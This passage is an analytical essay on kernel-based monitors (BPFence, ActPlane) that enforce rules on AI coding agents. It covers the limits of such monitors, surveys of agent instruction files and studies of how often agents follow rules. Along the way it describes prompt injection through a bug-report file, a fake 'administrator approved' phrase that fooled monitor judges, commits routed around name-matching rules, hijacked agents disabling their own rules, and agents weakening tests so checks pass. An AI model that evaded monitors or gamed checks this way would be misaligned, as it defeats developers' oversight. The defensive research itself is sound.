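eBPF programs can't request more memory as they run, so BPFence stores its records in maps whose size the operator fixes in advance. Each "once" condition takes one entry per monitored process or container. When the map of pending deadlines fills up, the kernel discards the least recently used entry, and BPFence may then miss a violation. Galletta's pseudocode also seems to keep only one pending deadline per process for each rule, so opening a second file would overwrite the deadline for the first.

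These limits affect the automaton for "tests before commit". BPFence never clears a "once" record while the process or container exists, so its core language can forbid a commit until the tests have run at least once, but it can't return to "untested" after each edit. BPFence can copy a process's history to its children, but the test runner and Git are usually separate children of the same shell, so the rule would have to apply to the whole container. ActPlane enforces ordering rules on coding agents specifically.

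A simple rule language has the advantage that a program can analyse it. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can determine this if counters only increase and rules compare them only with fixed limits. Rules restricted in this way can still express spending caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

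Galletta tested BPFence with seven rules based on known attacks. One rule denied network connections to a process that had read a sensitive file, which is close to Schneider's example from 2000. For each rule, he ran one program that imitated the attack and another that did similar but legitimate things. BPFence stopped six of the attacks and raised an alert for the seventh, which exhausted the machine's resources. It left all the legitimate programs alone, but one such program per rule is little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

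The monitor slowed programs moderately. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds on Galletta's laptop without a monitor. A rule with one clause added 240 nanoseconds, or 18.2%, and one with 20 clauses added 295. A rule that relied on ten remembered conditions added 432, or 32.8%. Working out the file's path accounted for about 70% of the time added by the simplest rule. In a test where nothing suspicious happened, a web server handled 5.5% fewer requests per second with two of the attack rules loaded.

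Galletta also proves that the automaton reports a violation only when the trace breaks the rule, and that it detects every violation if it receives all the relevant events. The proofs concern the rule as written. If an administrator's deployment script read an SSH key, connected to another machine and then started a program, BPFence would kill it as it would the attacker's script.

### Two runs with the same events

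The deployment script and the attack differ in who wanted them, and the trace doesn't record that. A more careful example shows that no improvement to the monitor can solve this problem.

Suppose a project contains a file of bug reports, `issues.txt`, and a stranger has added a line telling coding agents to make login sessions last a year. In run A, the user asks the agent to read the reports, fix the login bug and make sessions last a year. In run B, the user asks it only to read the reports and fix the bug, but the agent also follows the stranger's instruction. In both runs the agent opens `issues.txt`, fixes the bug, opens `settings.py` and writes the same bytes to it. The rule "change only what the user asked for" permits the write to `settings.py` in run A and forbids it in run B.

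The two runs use identical files and differ only in the user's request. That request goes to the model in an encrypted message, so a sandbox that doesn't decrypt it receives the same events in both runs.

A deterministic monitor gives the same response to the same trace. Since the traces of runs A and B are identical up to the disputed write, the monitor must allow both writes or refuse both. It makes an error in run B if it allows them and in run A if it refuses them. A longer memory, a faster processor or a language model inside the monitor would not change this, as long as the monitor receives only these events.

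Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the monitor allows the write with probability *p*, it lets the injected change through with probability *p* and blocks the requested change with probability 1 − *p*. To let through only 5% of injected changes, it would have to block 95% of requested ones.

Real runs can differ in small ways. For example, a longer request makes a longer encrypted message, and the agent may read files in a different order. These differences help a monitor only to the extent that they are related to what the user asked for. Ray makes this precise with a classical result from statistics. For any fixed information and any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, and combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. If the information is distributed the same way in permitted and forbidden runs, no monitor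 using it can do better than the coin toss above.

### Four ways to respond

The argument depends on the two runs producing the same events and on both being able to occur. A designer therefore has four options: accept one error, accept the other, make the runs produce different events, or prevent one of the runs from occurring.

Refusing both writes is sound but not transparent. The developer makes `settings.py` read-only and changes it by hand when necessary, much as Codex users have to commit outside its workspace sandbox. How much this hinders the agent depends on how often it needs the forbidden action. As a rough indication, Ray reports results from 949 simulated tasks in which a small language model decided whether to block each of an agent's tool calls. This monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4%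 to 18.0%.

Allowing both writes is reasonable if the mistake does little harm or somebody will catch it. The change to `settings.py` stays inside the project, where a developer can find and reverse it when reviewing the agent's work. The same policy would be a poor choice for an email, which the monitor can't take back once it's sent.

The developer can also give the monitor more information so it can tell the two runs apart. The harness might pass on the user's request, or the monitor might ask the user to confirm the change. Several recent designs give the kernel a description of the task for this purpose. Ray proves that more information never worsens the best achievable trade-off, though it doesn't always improve it.

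He also measured how well language models use such information. He took the final tool call from each of 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and made two versions with the same call and the same instruction behind it. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output. A judge that received only the call could do no better than 50% at picking out the unauthorised version. When judges also received the source, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.7%, but models with 3 billion and 0.5 billion made little or no use of it, scoring 56.1% and 50%.

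In this test the label naming the source was always correct, but an attacker will try to supply false information. In a separate experiment, Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A monitor that relies on extra information therefore has to get it from a component that the attacker can't influence, and that component becomes part of the trusted computing base.

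The fourth option is to change the environment so that the forbidden run can't occur. If the agent never reads text from strangers while it has permission to change the project, run B can't happen, and the monitor can allow the write without error. The developer could have one agent summarise the bug reports and another write the code, but the summary might still contain the stranger's instruction. Removing what the attack needs is more reliable. An OpenShell agent holds only a placeholder for a password, so it can't write the real one into a public file, whatever instructions it has read.

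### Rules that need history and rules that need meaning

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that an operating system cannot observe what happens in the layers above it. In the paper's example, the kernel can restrict which files a web browser writes to, but the browser itself has to control which cookies go to which website. The paper uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between the terms in which a rule is written and the level at which it is enforced. It describes this gap as especially wide for agents, because they turn plain-language requests directly into tool calls.

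The cookie example is correct. The kernel can't make the decision because it has no information about which site a cookie belongs to. If the browser handled each site in a separate process and gave the kernel a list of which process served which site, the kernel could block one site's process from connecting to another site's server. It would then be enforcing a rule about websites without interpreting cookies, so the example doesn't show that kernels are limited to simple rules.

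Ray's main theorem assumes that a monitor receives a fixed set of correct yes-or-no facts about each action, such as "this message contains personal data". Given these facts, the monitor can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can recognise, from the history and the facts, when a run has broken it. The monitor can record the history itself, but it needs another source for the facts.

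Three of the rules below come from Ray's example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money.

| Rule | What the monitor can keep | What it must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Commit only after the tests have passed | Whether they have passed since the last edit | Which command runs the tests, and what counts as an edit or a commit |
| Transfer no more than a set amount per recipient per day | A running total for each recipient | The amount and recipient of each transfer, and a reliable clock |
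| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | A signal when the user does so |
| Send no personal data to recipients who aren't on a list | The list | Whether each message contains personal data |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal rule languages cannot express words such as "sensitive" and "harmful". That is true if the language has to define them, but a formal rule can use "sensitive" as a name for a fact that somebody else supplies. The paper proposes a similar approach, in which a set of named terms and their interpretations specifies what counts as sensitive and which sites the user trusts.

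The paper also sets a demanding standard for translating plain-language rules into formal ones. Both versions should allow the same actions in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the plain-language wording is ambiguous, so any automatic check will be uncertain.

The facts in the table also differ in how often someone has to supply them. A developer can name the test command once, before the agent starts. But nobody can decide in advance whether a message contains personal data, because the agent hasn't written it yet, so a person or program has to read each message before it is sent.

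## The rules that 64 software projects give their agents

How much the limits on monitors matter in practice depends on which rules people write. Many software projects keep their rules for coding agents in a text file named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of a session. These files mix background ("The backend uses Express with TypeScript") with rules ("Never push to main directly"). For the ActPlane paper, Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 projects and sorted the rules by what a monitor would have to observe to check each one.

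### Collecting and labelling the statements

Zheng and colleagues chose public projects on GitHub, favouring recent ones related to AI agents. They left out projects that were inactive, had no code or had fake popularity ratings. Their snapshot from 23 May 2026 contains 84 instruction files. The median project had about 20,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

Language models split the files into 2,116 statements, each containing a single claim or demand. The models labelled each statement with its type, its topic, the kind of enforcement it would need, and the knowledge needed to apply it. A script confirmed that the statements matched the original text word for word and covered all of it. Claude and Codex agents then cross-checked the results, and human annotators reviewed 100 statements.

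A statement counts as a policy if it requires, forbids or sets conditions on something the agent does. By this definition, 1,361 statements (64%) were policies, and the rest were descriptions. One project's files contained no policies, and another's were 97% policies.

### Four tiers of rules

Zheng and colleagues went through four tiers in order and put each policy in the first one that fitted.

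| Tier | Share of policies | Example | What a check has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | The agent's reasoning or the style of its messages |
| File content | 38% | "Prefer const over let." (two ways to declare a variable in JavaScript) | The text of a file |
| Single event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." | One command, file access or connection |
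| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." | The order of events, or where data came from |

The rules in the bug-fix example are similar to rules in these projects. "Write only inside the project" would be a single-event rule. The rule about secrets resembles "Data read from .env must not reach the network", which spans several events. The rule about acting only on authorised systems is closest to "Do not update dependencies without approval". Zheng and colleagues call this a single-event rule because a monitor can recognise the update. But enforcing it also requires knowing whether anyone approved the update.

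Some of these classifications are debatable. "Update docs when behavior changes" is in the several-events tier, but the rule as written requires a judgement about meaning. A monitor can record that a code file changed and a documentation file didn't, but some code changes, such as renaming a variable, don't change what the program does.

Other rules in this tier require a follow-up action, such as "if you change specs, also update the SDK". These are liveness properties, meaning that something must eventually happen, so a monitor has to check them at a chosen later action. For example, one rule requires the agent to rerun a code generator after changing a schema. ActPlane checks this when the agent commits and warns the agent if the generator hasn't run.

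Rules that span several events are a minority, but 81% of the projects have at least one.

### The difference between 83% and 45%

Zheng and colleagues call the last three tiers "system-observable". These tiers contain 1,127 policies, or 83%, a figure that features prominently in the paper. A kernel monitor can't enforce all of these policies, because about 520 are rules about file content, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. Without them, 607 policies remain, or 45%. Zheng and colleagues blur the distinction between observable and enforceable policies when they claim that most policies require enforcement at the operating-system level.

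The kernel is poorly suited to applying a rule like "Prefer const over let". It would have to parse JavaScript and check whether the code later reassigns the variable, in which case `let` is correct. Programs also often write a file in pieces, and an unfinished file may break a rule that the finished one follows. Zheng and colleagues recommend leaving such rules to linters, programs that check source code for style and likely mistakes. A developer could still have the kernel block each commit until the linter succeeds, which turns a rule about content into a rule about order.

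When a language model translated the 607 policies into ActPlane's rule language, 66% of the resulting clauses notified the agent instead of stopping it.

### From "run the tests" to `go test`

Most of the observable rules are also incomplete. Only 26.4% state every command, path or pattern that a check would need. Another 64.2% require knowledge of the project, such as what "the full test suite" refers to. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, often because they contain an exception such as "unless explicitly requested". In total, 73.6% of the observable rules need information that isn't in the rule, and the figure is 95% for rules that span several events.

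Most of the rules that are complete as written are about file content, and 42% of file-content rules are complete. The other complete rules number roughly 80, or about 13% of the 607 rules that a kernel monitor could enforce. An administrator could therefore copy only about 6% of all the surveyed policies straight from the instruction files into a kernel monitor.

One of the projects, cc-connect, uses the programming language Go. To enforce "run the tests before committing" there, someone has to settle four things:

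1. The command that runs the tests is `go test`.
2. The tests have passed if that command ends with exit status 0, the usual code for success.
3. A result is out of date once the agent writes to any file ending in `.go`.
4. A commit is a start of the program `git` with the argument `commit`.

The resulting ActPlane rule kills a `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last write to a `.go` file. An agent can find all four answers by reading the project, so Zheng and colleagues want agents to write such rules themselves.

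The concrete rule is still looser than the sentence it came from. According to its error message, the agent should run `go test ./...`, which tests all of the project's packages, but the rule checks only for `go` and `test`. An agent could therefore commit after testing a single package. The rule also wouldn't require a new test run after a change to a data file that the tests read. If someone noticed the first problem, the project could fix it by putting the full test run in a script with its own name and having the rule check for that script.

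### How far to trust the percentages

A much larger survey supports the overall proportion of rules. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. On average, a project's statements were 52.6% rules, 29.8% descriptions and 17.6% references, such as commands and pointers to other files. Without the references, rules make up 64%, the same as in the 64 projects. The match may be partly coincidence, since Zarzycki averaged over projects while Zheng and colleagues pooled all statements. Zarzycki didn't sort rules by how a monitor could enforce them, so the survey can't be used to check the 45% figure.

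Zarzycki's results give a reason for caution about labels made by language models. Two of the models he used agreed closely with each other. But when Zarzycki himself labelled 60 statements before seeing the models' answers, the models matched his choice of subject only 43–50% of the time. They agreed with him 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. Cross-checking by Claude and Codex agents is therefore weak evidence that the ActPlane labels are right. Zheng and colleagues write that their annotators confirmed the labels on the 100 statements, but they give no agreement rate.

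Judging whether a rule is observable seems especially hard for a model. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to pick out instructions whose effects would be visible in the files an agent produces. The model picked 75% of the clear and concrete instructions, but in a sample that a human checked, the share was only 51%. "Observable" has a narrower meaning here than in the ActPlane survey, and the model was probably weaker than the survey's. Still, nearly all of its errors were instructions it wrongly counted as observable, and a similar bias in the survey would make both the 83% and the 45% too high.

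Zheng and colleagues report in ActPlane that 70.1% of the projects have more policies than descriptions, but no whole number of projects out of 64 gives that percentage. The closest is 45, which gives 70.3%. The reported figure would fit 67 projects, so it may come from an earlier version of the sample.

Zheng and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because the survey supports the need for ActPlane, the tool they built. They define "OS-enforceable" as what ActPlane can enforce, so a generous reading of its abilities makes the category larger. I would trust the 45% more if a separate group had labelled the same policies, but the rough picture doesn't depend on the exact figure.

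The survey covers only popular coding projects, many of them about AI agents. An assistant that answers customers' emails or makes payments would have different rules, probably including more about who may receive what. Each rule also counts once in the percentages, so a preference about declaring variables has the same weight as a ban on leaking passwords.

### How often agents follow written rules

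Instruction files work only if the model follows them, and agents don't reliably follow even trivial rules. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put one instruction in a `CLAUDE.md` file, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked the code from 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions in the main experiments, and the comment never appeared without the instruction.

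The length of the file and the position of the instruction made no detectable difference to compliance. Neither did a second file that told the agent never to put comments inside functions. The task mattered much more. Compliance was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, though McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and the pattern varied between tasks.

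Developers usually give several instructions at once. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 358 coding tasks from GitHub issues and had a language model add constraints to each one. The constraints were of 78 types, drawn from what developers had told coding agents, such as limiting changes to one folder or reproducing a bug before fixing it. A typical task had about eight constraints, plus one or two relations between them, such as a required order. The constraints appeared in the developer's request, not in an instruction file. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness, checking both the finished code and the log of the agent's actions.

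The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with the Cline harness, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied every item on only 19.0% of tasks. It completed 43.6% of tasks, so on at least 24.6% of tasks it produced a working solution but failed at least one item. Agents did worst on relations that required one action before another, satisfying 46.7% of them on average, compared with 58.1% of those that required two things in any order. Some of these failures may be skipped actions rather than actions in the wrong order, because an ordering item passes only if the agent does both actions.

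The 19.0% understates what the agent could reasonably have achieved. Five engineers judged 94% of the constraints from 50 tasks feasible. If the other 6% were spread evenly, nearly 40% of tasks would contain a constraint that no agent could meet. But the ordering result may be too high, because a language model judged many of these items and sometimes accepted the right actions in the wrong order where human reviewers didn't.

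*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar gap when the rules came from several sources, including projects' instruction files. The eight models tested passed 80–86% of individual checks, but passed every check on only 10–28% of tasks. Tasks had an average of 33 checks, and a model failed the task if it failed any one of them.

Voria and colleagues studied real work instead of benchmark tasks. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction, then ran these programs on commits that agents had made while the instruction was in force. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could check. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These rates are rough because the median instruction had only three relevant commits, and a manual review found that 71.3% of the checking programs were correct.

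Voria and colleagues found that instructions about the development process had an average compliance of 34.0%, the lowest of any category with at least 50 instructions. However, this category had exactly 50, and its difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant when they included only instructions with more commits. In the ActPlane survey, the same topic accounts for 39.5% of the rules that span several events.

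None of these studies involved an attacker trying to make the agent break its rules, and the newest models may do better. Voria and colleagues had to leave out many instructions about building and running software, because a commit doesn't show which programs the agent ran. One of their examples is "Run the linter". The finished files don't show whether the agent did this, but the kernel would have received the request to start the linter.

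## Running the tests before committing

The kernel handles the start and end of every program on its machine, so it receives the events needed to enforce rules about the order in which programs run. Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane enforces such rules on coding agents. ActPlane and BPFence both use eBPF to keep each rule's state inside the Linux kernel, but only ActPlane lets a test result go out of date and sends the agent an explanation when a rule stops it.

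### The rule, clause by clause

One of ActPlane's example rules comes from cc-connect, the Go project whose test rule needed four details before a monitor could check it. The finished rule has these parts:

| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| `source AGENT = exec "claude"` | Attaches the label `AGENT` to any process that starts the program `claude` |
| `kill exec "git" "commit"` | Names the target, a start of `git` with the argument `commit`, and the response |
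| `if AGENT` | Limits the rule to processes that carry the label |
| `unless after exec "go" "test"` | Makes an exception once `go` has run with the argument `test` |
| `exits 0` | Counts that run only if it ended normally with status 0 |
| `since write "**/*.go"` | Cancels the exception after a write to any file ending in `.go` |

A final `because` clause holds the message for the agent.

The rule applies only to commits made by processes that carry the label. A process passes its labels to the programs it starts and the files it writes, and any program that reads one of those files picks up the labels too. This should deal with the attack that Bao and colleagues staged, in which the system's scheduler ran a script the agent had left behind. The scheduler's process doesn't descend from the agent, but it would acquire the label by reading the script. A developer's own terminal normally has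 no label, so the rule doesn't apply to commits made from it.

### Edit, test, edit, commit

Zheng and colleagues call the exception a gate. It starts closed, and the agent can commit only while it is open. Suppose the agent fixes the login bug, passes the tests, renames a variable and then tries to commit:

| Step | Event in the kernel | Gate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | A write to `login.go` | Closed |
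| Run the tests | `go` starts with the argument `test` and exits with status 0 | Open |
| Rename a variable | A write to `login.go` | Closed |
| Commit | `git` starts with the argument `commit` | Closed, so ActPlane kills `git` |

The agent then receives the `because` message, an instruction to run the tests first. If the agent runs them and they pass, the gate opens and the next commit succeeds. ActPlane keeps the gate's state for the agent's whole process lineage, so a test run in one tool call counts for a commit in a later one.

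A check in the kernel can catch test failures that the shell's exit status hides. Agents often shorten long test output by sending it through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. By default, the shell then reports the exit status of `tail`, which is 0 even if the tests failed. A harness that relied on that status would accept the failed run. ActPlane reads the exit status of `go` itself, so it still blocks the commit.

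The `since` clause only roughly tracks whether a test result is still valid. A formatter closes the gate even if it changes only spacing. Deleting a `.go` file is an `unlink` in ActPlane's language, not a `write`, so the rule as written seems to leave the gate open after a deletion that breaks the program. Because the gate opens when the test process exits, it would also open after an edit made during the run, which the tests may not have covered.

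Small differences in wording also matter. In the project's README, Zheng and colleagues give a version of the rule for a JavaScript project that leaves out `exits 0`, so it allows a commit even after a test run in which every test fails.

### Block, kill and notify

A rule can respond to a forbidden action in three ways. With `block`, the kernel rejects the system call before it runs, and the process can try something else. With `kill`, ActPlane ends the process just after the operation that triggered the rule. With `notify`, the action goes ahead and the agent receives a message.

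For the commit rule, `kill` can work as well as `block`, because the rule triggers when `git` starts, before Git has written the commit. Another of ActPlane's example rules protects a folder that gives direct access to a company's cloud storage, so deleting a file there deletes the stored data. That rule uses `block`, because `kill` would stop the process only after its first deletion.

ActPlane can block an action only if eBPF is among the kernel's active security modules, and the documentation for its loader includes a function that checks for this. Otherwise, Zheng and colleagues explain, rules can only notify or kill. ActPlane also needs administrator rights to load its program into the kernel, though it then runs the agent as an ordinary user.

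A notification doesn't enforce anything by itself. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still leave the action possible, from an effective gate, which changes what can happen next. By this standard, most of the clauses that a language model wrote for the 607 enforceable policies in the 64-project survey are advisory, since only 29% block and 5% kill. A notification may be enough for reminders such as "regenerate the code after changing the schema", but a hijacked agent can ignore it.

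When an action matches a rule, ActPlane's kernel program reports it to an ordinary program, which passes an explanation to the agent through hooks in Claude Code or Codex. If the hooks fail, the kernel still blocks the action or kills the process, but the agent receives only an unexplained error.

### Rules an agent inherits and rules it writes

Zheng and colleagues intend for agents to write their own rules, but an agent that can write rules might also remove them. ActPlane addresses this with policy domains, each of which is the set of rules that governs a process and its descendants. A child domain inherits all its parent's rules and can add more, but it can't remove or weaken an inherited one.

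Suppose an administrator loads the commit rule before starting the agent. The agent later starts a helper agent to write documentation and adds a rule that the helper may change only the `docs` folder. Both rules now apply to the helper, and it can't remove either of them.

A checker inside the kernel examines each change an agent submits. It accepts new labels, new rules and narrower scope, but rejects changes to inherited rules. It also rejects any new label that would satisfy the `unless` clause of an inherited rule, because an agent could use one to get around the rule. Support for adding ordering conditions to a running system is still incomplete, and Zheng and colleagues list extending it as future work.

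Whoever writes a rule can also disable it within their own domain. This is reasonable for a rule the agent wrote to keep its own work in order, but such a rule can't protect anyone from the agent. If a prompt injection takes control, the agent can switch off its own rules. It might also never write the rule that would have stopped the attack, or write it with an exception that allows the attack.

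An inherited rule applies whatever the agent reads later, so only inherited rules with `block` or `kill` can give a safety guarantee. The guarantee covers the rule as loaded and assumes that the agent can't obtain administrator rights, which would let it remove the monitor. A language model can write the rule instead of a human if it does so before the agent starts and doesn't read material from strangers. Its mistakes then become part of the policy, but an attacker can't add to them during the task.

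### A comparison on 190 traces

To test whether ActPlane works better than checks on tool calls, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the 607 rules, taken from 15 projects. Twenty concerned single events and 18 concerned several. For each rule, a Codex agent wrote five short records of coding work. Two followed the rule, and one of these looked like a violation. The other three broke it in different ways:

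- A direct violation used an ordinary tool call.
- A script violation put the forbidden action in a script and then ran the script.
- A hidden violation put the action inside something that looked harmless from outside.

This produced 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. A separate agent with no access to the traces translated the rules into the form each system needed, except for a filter that used the rules in plain language. The researchers then replayed each trace and let the agent under test continue for up to five more steps. An outcome counted as correct if the system left a compliant trace alone, or if it caught a violation and the agent responded to the correction.

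| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because it would leave all 76 compliant traces alone. The three checks on tool calls scored only slightly higher. They performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane detected 77.2% of all violations, while the three checks detected between 34% and 40%.

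The gap is this large partly because two thirds of the violations in the traces were indirect. Nobody knows how common such violations are in ordinary work. If most agents break rules through plain tool calls, a simple filter would come much closer to ActPlane. The filter in the main experiment also used a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters. A repeat of the experiment with a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced a similar score for ActPlane (77.4%) and the same ranking.

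ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, or 24%. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of these to rules that the translating agent had made too broad. They tried to fix rules that were too narrow by showing the agent the evidence from each of the 28 failed violation traces and letting it revise the rule once. The revised rules succeeded on 26. This result is encouraging for debugging rules, but it is little evidence of how they would handle new violations, because the test reused the traces that had guided the revision. The researchers don't report whether the revised rules interfered with more compliant work.

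### What the explanations contributed

The version without explanations used the same kernel engine and detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as the version with them. But the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when it received the rule's message. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know why an action failed before it can correct itself.

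The conclusion is plausible, because an agent that receives "permission denied" after `git commit` may suspect a broken repository and start changing file permissions. With the message "run the tests before committing", the agent has less to guess. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice for a system that checks sequences of tool calls. The system returns each refusal to the agent, which can then try again without involving the user.

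But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The language model that judged the outcomes was instructed to count a notification as a success if it identified the violation and the agent could see it. The agent didn't have to finish the task, or even keep running after the intervention. Without explanations, a rule that only notifies has no visible effect, so the judge would have to count a correctly detected violation as a failure.

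The scoring may also explain why the version without explanations interfered with only one compliant trace. The judge counted any visible warning on compliant work as an error, and this version showed few warnings. Zheng and colleagues checked 50 random judgments and those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. This supports the judge's accuracy under its instructions, but the 97.7% is still closer to a measure of how often agents were told about a violation than of how often they corrected it.

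### Unsafe requests and ordinary coding tasks

A second experiment used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks in which an agent is asked to do something harmful, such as sending out passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, a language model read the description and wrote rules for the files, commands and connections mentioned in it. The model found nothing concrete to restrict in 58 tasks. ActPlane loaded the rules before the agent started, at a level where the agent couldn't change them.

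The agent produced an unsafe outcome on 106 tasks without ActPlane and on 28 of those tasks with it, a reduction of 74%. ActPlane also activated on 16% of the tasks that the agent had already handled safely, because a harmless action resembled the forbidden one.

These tasks suit ActPlane because the description given to the rule writer often named the harmful action, so the writer knew what to forbid. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives later, in material that the rule writer deliberately never reads. The experiment shows that ActPlane can stop a harmful action someone anticipated, but it doesn't measure how often people or models will anticipate such actions.

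The 28 failures had three causes. In some tasks the harm was in a chat message, and in others it was in the text of a file. ActPlane inspects neither. In the rest, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file through a service running in another container. The rule writer had forbidden the right effect in these tasks, but the agent used a path that ActPlane didn't monitor.

Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane on 21 ordinary coding tasks from OctoBench. Scores on the user's requests rose by 9.9 points, while scores on the checks labelled as compliance rose by only 2.8. A second agent read each task and wrote the rules, then revised them 110 times as the work went on. With so few tasks, the gain could be partly chance. Some of it may also come from the second agent's advice during the task, which doesn't require a kernel monitor.

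The rules slowed whole workloads only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's session took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. Individual operations slowed much more. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules instead of 0.58, but this matters little because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model that takes seconds to reply. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from an interruption.

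### What exit status 0 establishes

When the commit rule allows a commit, the kernel has verified that a program called `go` ran with the argument `test` and exited with status 0, and that nothing wrote to a `.go` file afterwards. The developer wanted to know that the committed code works. Jarmak distinguishes two ways a check can fail to establish this. The check may not have run properly on the intended version of the code, or its result may not distinguish good code from bad.

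Git itself can cause the first kind of failure. Before committing, the agent stages files, telling Git which versions to record. Suppose it stages a broken `login.go`, then repairs the file and passes the tests, but forgets to stage the repair. Its commit satisfies every condition in the rule, but Git records the broken version, which the tests never ran on.

The rule also assumes that any program started under the name `go` is the real Go toolchain. OpenShell's check for network access is stricter because it records a fingerprint of the program's file, and a test rule could do the same.

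The second kind of failure concerns the tests. `go test` exits with status 0 for a package that has no test files. Pytest, a common test runner for Python, returns an error status when it finds no tests, so the same ActPlane rule would be stricter in a Python project. Even a large set of tests may not cover the login code. The agent can also change the tests, because in a Go project they are `.go` files next to the code. If it weakens a failing test, the rule requires another test run, which passes.

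A check on tool calls could require more evidence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system in which ordering rules can depend on the output of the earlier action. In the paper's example, a shop's agent may look up an order only after a tool has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. On simulated customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and in 100% with it. A similar rule for code could allow a commit only if the test output lists at least 200 passing tests.

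The guarantee depends on every action passing through the check, an assumption that Sapien also makes explicitly. This is realistic for a customer-service agent with a fixed set of tools, but a coding agent with a shell can commit from inside a script. A check on tool calls would then miss both the commit and the absence of a test run. The agent could also influence the test output, because the program that prints it runs the agent's own code.

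A project can combine the two approaches by writing a script that runs all the tests, counts them, and exits with status 0 only if the count hasn't fallen. If the script is outside the folders the agent can write to, an ActPlane rule can name it in place of `go test`. The kernel would then require the script to succeed before a commit. The people who maintain the script would still have to judge whether its tests are good enough.

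### Commits that never start Git

The rule can also miss commits, because it checks for a program named `git`. Many code editors and programming libraries include their own Git client, which can create the same commit under a different program name, so an agent could get round the rule without being malicious.

Another rule in the README shows that matching a command by name can block harmless actions and miss forbidden ones. Zheng and colleagues use the rule to stop agents from creating Git branches, and it kills any `git` process started with the argument `branch`. That includes `git branch` on its own, which only lists the existing branches, but not `git switch`, which can create a branch with the right option.

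Some system calls are also equivalent, but these are easier to list. *ClawLess* (2026), which describes a security model for agents, gives the example of `open` and `openat`, which do almost the same thing. A rule about opening files has to cover both. Linux has a fixed and fairly stable set of system calls, so an engineer can work through it once. But nobody can list every program that can make a commit, because the agent can write a new one. This limitation affects much of what ActPlane does, since 60% of the clauses translated from the 64 projects concern program starts.

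One remedy is to block the effect of a commit, whichever program makes it. A commit moves a branch to a new version, and Git usually stores each branch's position in a small file under `.git`. A rule against changing these files would cover any client that stores branches the same way. It would also stop the agent from creating a branch or undoing a commit, unless the rule had exceptions.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and uses the command's system calls to infer what it did, such as copying or uploading a file. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows those actions, so the names of the programs matter much less. Tests with automatically generated commands and a hostile agent still exposed gaps in the early versions, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file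 a second name.

Tether's vocabulary consists of general actions such as reading, copying and sending, so it has no term for a commit or a test run. Someone would have to define "commit" in terms of those actions, and would again face the problem of recognising a commit. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that no such monitor can detect a harmful edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

### A check at the shared repository

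Most projects keep their official history in a shared repository on a server, where developers upload their commits. Developers usually test before committing to keep broken code out of that history, so the server is a natural place for the check. GitHub and similar services can refuse any update to a project's main branch until chosen tests have passed on the proposed commit.

This arrangement avoids several of ActPlane's difficulties. Every route to the main branch goes through the server, whether the agent used Git, a library or a program of its own. The server can also run the tests itself, on a clean machine that the agent doesn't control. Because Git identifies each commit by a fingerprint of its contents, the server can attach the test result to the exact version it is about to accept. A file that the agent forgot to stage would be missing from that version, so the tests would run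 on the broken code.

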